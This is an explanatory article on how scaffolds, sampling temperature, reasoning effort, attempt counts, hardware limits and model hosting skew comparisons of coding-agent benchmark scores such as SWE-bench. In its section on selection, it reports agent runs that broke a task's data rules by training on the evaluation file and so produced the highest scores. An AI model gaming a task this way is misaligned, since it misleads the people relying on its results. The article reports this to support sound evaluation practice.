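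The correction can even have the wrong sign. Agentless did worse than epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but better with GPT-4o, and the interaction was 75.5 tasks. These are public submissions with the problems described above, so they don't prove that the scaffolds' designs caused the reversal. But the direction also reversed in Dan and colleagues' controlled test, where moving from mini-SWE-agent to Pi raised GLM-5.3's score by about a point and lowered Inkling's by 5.8.

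A statistical model can make a fixed correction for each scaffold look more reliable than it is. *Coding Agents Have Converged* modeled each public score as the sum of one number for the scaffold and one for the model, which explained 98.9% of the variation. But the data covered only 20 combinations of ten scaffolds and seven models, and with 16 free parameters, almost any set of 20 scores would fit well. Six of the nine interactions the researchers tested directly were statistically significant.

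Interaction also means that you can't always divide a gap between two systems into a share for the model and a share for the scaffold. These are Liu and Han's results for two models on the 445 Verified tasks, with DeepSeek's scores averaged over two runs:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | OpenCode's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | −9.2 |
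| DeepSeek's lead in points | 2.5 | 13.5 | |

If the only published scores were DeepSeek's in OpenCode and Qwen's in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek would lead by 4.3 points. Comparing the models in mini-SWE-agent attributes 2.5 points of this lead to the model and 1.8 to the scaffold. Comparing them in OpenCode attributes 13.5 points to the model and −9.2 to the scaffold. Both calculations are correct and equally natural.

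Some of Qwen's responses hit the output length limit, and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue a response that has been cut off. This probably causes much of the 9.2-point difference. Fixing it might remove most of that difference, and any correction based on the old scores would then be wrong.

### One scaffold for every model

Since corrections don't work, a claim about models needs a test designed for it. There are three main designs:

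| Design | Runs needed for four models | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold | 4 | Which model does better in that scaffold | Whether the order would hold in another |
| Native scaffolds | 4 | Which system does better as shipped | Whether the model or the scaffold made the difference |
| Every model in every native scaffold | 16 | How far the order depends on the scaffold | What would happen in a scaffold outside the test |

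The SWE-bench team created its Bash Only leaderboard to compare models more directly. Every model attempts the 500 Verified tasks in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The team prefers it to scaffolds with more tools because those are often tuned for particular models and benchmarks, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) explain in *CodeClash*, which also uses mini-SWE-agent.

Open-weight and proprietary models can score very close to each other when tested with the same scaffold. In Vals AI's September 2026 results for SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4%, three tasks behind Claude Opus 5's 97.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. However, the benchmark is too easy for these models to show much difference between them, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

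A common scaffold may be unfair to models trained in a different one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested DeepSWE-Preview, an open model trained in the R2E-Gym scaffold. They ran it ten times in R2E-Gym and ten times in nano-agent, their own minimal scaffold, which none of the models in the study had used in training. It averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in nano-agent, so it scored 3 percentage points lower outside its training scaffold.

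Familiarity may not explain even those 3 points. Qwen3-32B, the model DeepSWE-Preview started from, didn't have that training, yet it also scored 5.9 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent at temperature 0. R2E-Gym has more features and may simply help models of this kind more.

R2E-Gym worked poorly for Devstral-2, though. This larger open-weight model, also trained for coding agents, scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym and 63.5% in nano-agent. An evaluator using R2E-Gym for both models would have reported a near tie between Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-Preview. With nano-agent for both, Devstral-2 would have led by 32 points. Using a common scaffold therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

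Devstral-2 solved many more R2E-Gym tasks when it had several tries, which suggests that it often failed for reasons other than difficulty. An evaluator can look for such failures by counting the logged attempts that ended with a malformed tool call, a cut-off response or a full context window. If one model has many more of these failures than another, the scaffold is probably a poor fit for that model.

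Fine-tuned models seem most sensitive to a change of scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the models they started from varied far less. This matters especially for open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune one for a single scaffold. The largest general models seem less sensitive. On 391 Verified tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, its native scaffold, compared with 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code gave it no advantage.

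A common scaffold also needs maintenance. The tools in earlier versions of Epoch AI's Verified evaluation caused trouble for some models. Version 2.0.0, released on 12 February 2026, makes it easier for a model to use a familiar tool, because it offers a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's as well as a command line. Epoch AI also changed the environments and token limits in that release, so the higher scores in its rerun may not come from the new scaffold alone.

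The new scaffold shows the model its remaining token budget after every turn, and a model that exceeds the limit has to submit its work so far. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out results from before version 2.0.0, and anyone who copied an older score should drop it too. Comparing an old score for an open-weight model with a new one for a proprietary model would credit the proprietary model for Epoch AI's improvements.

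### Each model in its own scaffold

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. It reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's Verified score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores from native scaffolds also reflect any work each developer has done to fit its model and scaffold together.

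Many models don't have a native scaffold in the test. In Dan and colleagues' main results, most Claude and GPT models ran in Claude Code and Codex, while Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2% and Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%, but they ran in different scaffolds, so the 6-point gap doesn't isolate the difference between the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this by attributing each score to a system rather than to a model alone.

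A model can score higher in a third-party scaffold than in its developer's own. On the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.3% in Wong and colleagues' Confucius Code Agent, compared with the 52.0% that Anthropic had reported, and GPT-5.2 scored 59.0%, compared with OpenAI's 56.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.7% in Confucius, slightly above Anthropic's result for the stronger Opus model.

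These leads amount to about 17, 22 and 5 tasks out of 731. The developers' figures come from their own reports, so the hardware, time limits and containers may have differed too. The comparison with SWE-agent is better controlled because Wong and colleagues kept the environment the same. Confucius beat SWE-agent by 9.1 points with Sonnet 4.5 but only 2.8 with Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4.5 scores less than a point higher than Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent and more than 7 points higher in Confucius.

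Open-weight models can also score higher in an outside scaffold than their developers reported. Gupta and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-Next in their own scaffold and got 57.75% on SWE-Bench Pro, 13 points above the published 44.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the same model scored only about a point above its published result, and three other Qwen models scored 2 to 4 points below their published SWE-Bench Pro results. A model may therefore score higher or lower in another scaffold than its developer reported.

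Native scaffolds also change quickly. Liu and Han note that popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day, and their own experiment used several versions of Claude Code. Two scores for "Claude Code" from different months may come from noticeably different programs, so a report should give the version number.

### Every model in every scaffold

Running each model in each scaffold shows whether the order of the models holds. If model A beats model B in A's native scaffold, in B's native scaffold and in a neutral one, the scaffold probably doesn't explain A's lead. If the order changes, which model scores higher depends on the scaffold.

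The main drawback is cost. Dan and colleagues made 5,778 attempts to test nine combinations. They paid roughly $3 per task for their Claude Code and Gemini runs. At that rate, an experiment of the same size would cost about $17,000 without repeat runs, and would still cover only three models.

Proprietary scaffolds are also hard to use fairly with other developers' models. Claude Code reaches them through a compatibility layer, so a low score may reflect a fault in the connection. Wong and colleagues couldn't include Claude Code in their SWE-Bench Pro comparison because it didn't work with their container system. Scaffolds can also clash with the benchmark itself. In Dan and colleagues' test, Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the wrong version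 and the grader crashed. These counted as failures even though the agent's fix might have been correct.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) uses a cheaper design, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each in its native scaffold and in a shared neutral one. In a first pass over 256 private tasks in the native scaffolds, Claude scored 54.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.2%. Comparing these scores with those from the neutral scaffold can show how much each model gains from its own. If GPT-5.5 gained four points more than Claude, that would be enough to explain its 3.9-point lead.

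For four models, this takes eight runs instead of sixteen. It ranks both the systems as shipped and the models under the same conditions, which are the results readers usually want. It can't show how Claude would do in OpenAI's scaffold, but few people need to know that. The neutral scaffold still has to suit all the models, so if the budget allows more runs, a second neutral scaffold is the most useful addition. If Bjarnason and colleagues had tested only in R2E-Gym, readers wouldn't have known that Devstral-2 could score 63.5%.

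## Match temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts

An evaluator who fixes the model and scaffold still has to choose the temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts. Any of these choices can change a score by several points, and evaluators often leave them at defaults that differ between models.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make an agent repeatable

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the chance of picking a token is proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have chances of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the chances become about 88% and 12% at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

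Evaluators often choose a temperature of zero, hoping to get the same output on every run. The outputs usually still differ, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In a model, a different order changes the last digits of the token scores, so two nearly tied tokens can swap places.

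In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded such a swap. In one run, the model's probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another, they were 46.64% and 46.65%, which put "have" first. They tested small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a set of easy programming problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.67 points across the 12 combinations with the usual 16-bit numbers and 0.37 points with more precise 32-bit numbers.

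On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. The company asked an open Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 responses were identical, but in a separate speed test the change raised the time from 26 seconds to 42. Evaluators can make this change for an open-weight model on their own machine, but not for a proprietary model on its developer's servers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still lists evaluations among the uses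 where people wrongly assume that temperature zero gives repeatable results.

A changed word matters more for an agent, because everything it writes goes into its next prompt. The task `django__django-9296` asks for a change that lets programmers loop directly over the pages of Django's `Paginator`, a class that splits long lists into pages. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two attempts by the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt searched a single file, and the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second put the method in the right place and passed.

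The choice between "search" and "check" probably didn't cause the bad edit by itself, since many later tokens differed too. But once the first command returns different output in two attempts, there is little reason to expect both to produce the same patch.

### One shared temperature or each developer's own

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds, at temperature zero and at the temperature each developer recommends. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 Verified tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, so a lead of two or three points in a single run can easily be due to luck.

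Temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation between runs was higher at zero in four of the six comparisons and unchanged in the other two. With ten runs each, the increases could be due to chance.

The average scores show a much clearer effect:

| Model and recommended temperature | nano-agent, recommended | nano-agent, zero | R2E-Gym, recommended | R2E-Gym, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
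| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% | 34.9% | 35.4% |

When the temperature was set to zero instead of the recommended value, Devstral-2's score hardly changed, but DeepSWE-preview lost 11.0 points in one scaffold and 15.2 in the other. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trailed it by 3.1 at zero. An evaluator who tested both only at zero would have concluded that the extra training had made the model worse.

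Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of exploration, since a little randomness lets a model try approaches it would never pick at temperature zero. But DeepSWE-preview may do badly at zero simply because its developers trained it at a higher temperature. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Running each model at its developer's recommended temperature is fairer than using one shared value. A shared value may be normal for one model and very unusual for another, and here it lowered one model's score by 11 points but did not lower the other's. The recommendation should be public before the test, so that the evaluator can't try several temperatures and keep the best. A developer could still have tuned its recommendation on Verified. If you suspect this, you can run the model at a second temperature on newer tasks and see whether the recommended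 one still does better.

### What several attempts can measure

When an agent attempts each task more than once, the results can support two further measures. pass@k is the share of tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If it makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

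pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Of these, 20 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 100/120, or 83.3%. Another 4 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3.3%.

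| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 0% |

Calculating pass@3 as 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, instead of using the formula gives a result that is too low on average. This shortcut treats 40% as the agent's exact chance of success, when it is only an estimate from ten attempts.

In R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. It solved more than half the tasks at least once in five tries, but fewer than a sixth of them all five times. Pass^5 matters more for an agent that will work unattended.

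You can't work out pass@5 or pass^5 from pass@1. If DeepSWE-preview always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and no others, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Real models fall at different points between these extremes. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results varied less from one attempt to the next.

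Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 can make similar models look far apart. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 were half a point apart at pass@1, but comparing DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 (52.9%) with Devstral-2's pass@1 (34.9%) would show an 18-point gap.

### Averaging, counting any success and choosing one patch

A score based on "ten attempts per task" could be an average, a pass@10 or the score of patches chosen by a selector. Averaging ten runs estimates pass@1 more precisely but doesn't raise the expected score. pass@10 does raise it, but relies on the hidden tests to find the successful patch, and a user with a new bug doesn't have those tests. A selector chooses one patch per task without seeing the hidden tests, and the grader judges only that patch. This is a fair way to score a system, since a company could sell a product that works this way. But the system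 then includes the selector and all the extra attempts, so its score can't be compared with a pass@1 score.

Anthropic reported a main score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified when it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the announcement's footnote, this score is an average over 10 trials on all 500 tasks, using a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens and a simple scaffold with a command line and a file editor. Anthropic prompted the model to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. A version with a longer context window scored 78.2%, but Anthropic didn't use this as the main score because the longer window had been involved in recent technical problems.

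Anthropic got its "high compute" score of 82.0% by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke the repository's visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to pick one of the rest. The footnote doesn't give the number of attempts or the cost, and outsiders can't use the scoring model, so nobody else can reproduce the score.

Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists the figures from Anthropic's chart:

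| Model | Single attempt | Several attempts and a selector | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 74.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are a tenth of a point apart on single attempts, but comparing the highest figure for each model would put Sonnet 4 ahead by 7.4 points. Sonnet 4's highest figure, 80.2%, is also above its successor's 77.2%. Subtracting a standard bonus for the extra attempts wouldn't fix this, because the gain varies by model. Sonnet 4 trails Opus 4.1 by 1.8 points on single attempts but leads it by 0.8 with a selector.

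Published tables mix these scores. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), from a company that sells a coding agent, has a table that lists Verdent's agent at 82% pass@1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's official score with the same model at 77.2%. An asterisk marks the 82% as a result on 100 randomly chosen tasks. On all 500, Verdent's agent scored 76.1%, slightly below Anthropic's figure. The table also includes a pass@3 of 81.2% for Verdent and a score of 82.0% for Anthropic, but only Anthropic's system had to choose a patch without the hidden tests.

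Verdent argues that pass@3 is closer to how developers work, because they undo a failed change and try again. That is true when a failure is obvious, but a patch that fails the hidden tests may look fine to the developer, who would then have no reason to ask for another.

Selection also rewards attempts that break the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on flights the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs in their main experiment broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Taking the best-looking result would often have meant picking one of them. After rule-breaking runs were rejected, taking the best of three attempts still gave a reliably better program than a single attempt.

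### Reasoning effort and token caps

Anthropic's *Effort*, the current documentation for Claude models, states that the reasoning effort setting affects every token the model produces, including its tool calls. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. An agent that skips a check may submit a patch it would otherwise have corrected.

The same effort label can mean very different amounts of thinking. Anthropic describes effort as a signal to the model, not a strict budget, and warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 think by different amounts at the same level. The Princeton leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* sets strict budgets for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI. It defines "high" as 4,096 reasoning tokens, about a fiftieth of the thinking budget in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 test.

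Reporting that models ran at "default settings" doesn't specify their effort level, because defaults vary. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an evaluator who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and changes nothing else lowers the effort by one level. The default can also depend on the product. Opus 4.7 defaults to high in Anthropic's API but to xhigh, the next level up, in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left effort unset for the open-weight GLM-5.3, and their provider defaulted to the highest level. A comparison of GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 "at default settings" could therefore put GLM-5.3 at its highest effort and Opus 5.5 at medium.

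Raising the effort doesn't always raise the score. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 can overthink some tasks at the max level, and that Claude Fable 5.2's gains above high are uneven. A token limit can also undo the benefit. On Claude models, the output token limit covers both thinking and the reply, so a model that thinks longer may run out of tokens before writing its patch. For agentic coding with Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic advises setting the limit to the maximum of 128,000 tokens. An evaluator who raises the effort should check the logs for responses that were cut off.

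Caps on the number of actions also matter, and they are easy to overlook because they are usually scaffold defaults. Bjarnason and colleagues allowed 500 tool calls per attempt in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points lower in R2E-Gym, and some of that difference may come from the lower cap rather than the scaffold's tools or prompts.

### Settings that proprietary interfaces hide or fix

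Evaluators can't match temperatures if one of the models doesn't let them set it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 returns an error if it sets the temperature, or either of two related sampling settings, to anything but the default. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return the same error, although the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts these settings. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models up to the GPT-5 series generally accept no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

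Evaluators also can't turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so they can't compare either with an open-weight model that answers without thinking. Anthropic returns only summaries of Claude Fable 5's reasoning, but since May 2026 its interface has reported how many tokens a model used for thinking.

A proprietary system may switch models partway through a task. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the reported scores are averages over five trials at max effort with default sampling. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The score is valid for the system as Anthropic ran it, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone. The rival scores in the same table came from other developers' own reports, so their settings may have differed.

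Settings can also get lost between the evaluator and the model. Many evaluators reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to different providers. One gateway, OpenRouter, accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its standard reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who relied on that setting to compare low and high effort before then ran both at the default effort. The bug report *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models* describes a similar fault in the coding tool Cursor, which a user found by recording the tool's outgoing requests.

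Running a few tasks at the lowest and highest effort and comparing the token counts can catch many of these faults. If the counts are about the same, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machine don't have these restrictions and can record every setting. They still can't reproduce a proprietary model's conditions, because they don't know what its default temperature corresponds to. The most they can do is run the open-weight model as its developer recommends, run the proprietary one at its fixed defaults, and report both.

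### Matching by setting or by cost

Since effort labels don't correspond, one alternative is to give both systems the same amount of money per task. The two approaches can produce opposite results, as in this invented example:

| Effort | Proprietary system A | Cost per task | Open-weight system B | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70% | $0.50 | 66% | $0.10 |
| High | 76% | $1.20 | 72% | $0.30 |
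| Max | 78% | $3.00 | 75% | $0.60 |

When both run at high effort, A leads by 4 points. On a budget of about 50 to 60 cents per task, B leads by 5 points, because running B at max effort costs little more than running A at medium. B could also make four attempts at high effort for the price of one by A. If a selector chose among those attempts and raised B's score by 5 points, B would reach 77%, compared with A's 76%, before counting the cost of the selector.

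Matching by cost makes sense for someone choosing a product, but costs depend heavily on caching. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and cached, and agents resend most of their conversation with every step. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with a scaffold called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, mostly because of differences in caching. They also cite an experiment by Lawrence in which accounting for caching reversed several cost rankings. The costs on *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leave out caching, so they may overstate what a user would pay, and by more for some systems than for others.

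Prices also change while scores stay the same. In October 2026, Anthropic halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5, which made every earlier cost figure for that model out of date. An open-weight model can have several prices because different companies host it and some users run it on their own hardware. Token counts don't depend on prices, but models divide text into tokens differently. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, uses more tokens than Haiku 4.5 for the same text.

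To compare models' capability, it's best to run each at the effort level where it scores highest, chosen on separate tasks, and to publish the cost next to the score. To compare their value, it's best to compare scores at equal cost, using prices from a single date and including cache discounts. Matching effort labels is useful only for repeated tests of the same model, because two developers may mean different things by "high".

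## Match hardware, time limits and model hosting

A coding agent installs packages, compiles code and runs tests, so it needs a computer to work on as well as a model. If that computer runs out of memory or the time limit expires, an attempt can fail even though the agent was close to a correct fix. The model usually runs on other machines, and their speed and software affect the score too.

### Short peaks in memory use

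*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use every second during 144 attempts at SWE-rebench tasks. The attempts used Claude Code with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash. The scaffold needed about 185 MB. Running tests or installing packages pushed memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. On a task from pydicom, a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. The agent would have exceeded a 2 GB limit on that task, even though 2 GB is more than seven times its average use.

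Evaluators may not enforce the limits they publish. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle a stream of tasks, records a limit of 8 GiB per container but lets containers exceed it. Another evaluator could report the same limit and kill any container that exceeds it.

### Six resource settings on one benchmark

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains why the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of CPU and memory for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's provider let containers go over temporarily. On Anthropic's cluster, up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

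In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. The Claude model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. It gave detailed figures for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
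| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It barely raised the score because most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed, that would explain less than half of the increase. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

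The `bn-fit-modify` task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, as well as lowering both scores.

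Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied, and it hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. The effect was also smaller on SWE-bench, where raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. That would be about eight tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched. That threshold seems reasonable for ordinary setups, but it is too low if one evaluator enforced strict limits and the other had none.

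### Choosing limits that don't decide the result

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, the resources a container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap allows for short peaks in use. The benchmark's makers choose the limit by running the tasks at both levels and checking that the scores differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this test.

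With fewer attempts, a real two-point difference looks like noise, so the test is easier to pass. A limit chosen with one model may also be too tight for another that installs larger packages. Benchmark makers who calibrate this way should publish which models they used and how many attempts they made.

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Some tasks in 3.0 also failed because the budget didn't cover the work. For 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. Every task had the same time limit of eight hours.

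That limit can hold back one model in a comparison even though most frontier models rarely or never reach it. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it, and used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Some of Sonnet 5's attempts also exceeded the output token limit, which the makers hadn't raised to the 128,000 tokens available.

### Time limits reward fast hosting

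Dan and colleagues set a 50-minute limit on SWE-Bench Pro V2. This lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by at most 2 points, because 65 of the 78 attempts that reached the limit passed anyway, and more time could have helped only with the other 13 tasks. A short limit lowers scores more on Terminal-Bench, where unfinished work rarely passes.

CAIS allowed 100 minutes for tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, on machines with 8 CPUs and 16 GB of memory. Doubling the time limit changes the test, even when the tasks are the same. In September 2025, the Terminal-Bench team removed the agent OB-1 from the top of its leaderboard because OB-1's developers had set a 30-minute limit for every task. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that most tasks allowed five minutes and that the change gave OB-1 extra time on 75 of the 80 tasks. A day later, OB-1 was back in first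 place with a score obtained under the correct limits.

Even with equal limits, an agent gets more done if its model runs on a faster host. The time an attempt takes is roughly

n / v + u,

where n is the number of tokens the model writes, v is how many it writes per second, and u is the time spent on everything else, such as running tests. Suppose a model writes 120,000 tokens and its tools take 15 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, the attempt takes 55 minutes and misses a 50-minute limit. At 95 tokens per second, it takes 36 minutes.

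Speed differences of that size are realistic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 on its developer's own service with the same model accessed through a router that picked a host for each request. Average speed was about 90% higher with the router. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, so they have an interest in the result, but it is based on about a million requests.

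Model speed matters a lot for coding agents because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that model calls took most of the time on coding tasks. Zheng and colleagues measured the time after the container had started. Tools took about 20% of it with Haiku and 35% with GLM, and the model took the rest.

Agents' own choices can also waste time. In Terminal-Bench (2026), which describes a set of challenges with no time or hardware limits, agents often ran a full test suite that could take more than 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough. Two such runs would use most of a 50-minute budget. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents the time limit so they can plan around it.

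Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its API slows down under heavy traffic, but it hasn't measured the effect. Unlike a developer, an outside evaluator can't reserve machines for its tests. Capping tokens rather than relying on a time limit avoids the problem because a token cap doesn't depend on speed. Evaluators still need a time limit to stop stuck attempts, but they should set it high enough that few attempts reach it and publish how many did.

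### The same weights on different hosts

Many companies may host the same open-weight model, and its name alone doesn't tell you which software, numerical precision or context length they use. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, sent each host 4,000 requests in November 2025 and checked whether the resulting tool calls had the right format. These are some of the results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*:

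| Host or software | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM, run directly | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

Several other hosts matched Moonshot's result, even though Moonshot sells access to its own models and so benefits when other hosts look unreliable. DeepInfra made no format errors with one model version and many with the other, so a host's record with an older model is weak evidence of its reliability with a newer one.

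A small share of invalid calls can affect many attempts. If 87% of calls are valid and errors are independent, an agent that makes 12 calls has only a 19% chance of making no invalid ones. A good scaffold reports the error and lets the model try again, but this uses time and tokens.

A host can format every tool call correctly and still use tools on different requests than Moonshot's own service does. Moonshot measured this with a similarity score and considers 80% acceptable. Its own service averaged 84% when compared with itself, because the model's output is random. Groq's calls for K2 0905 were all valid, but it scored 69.5%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot.

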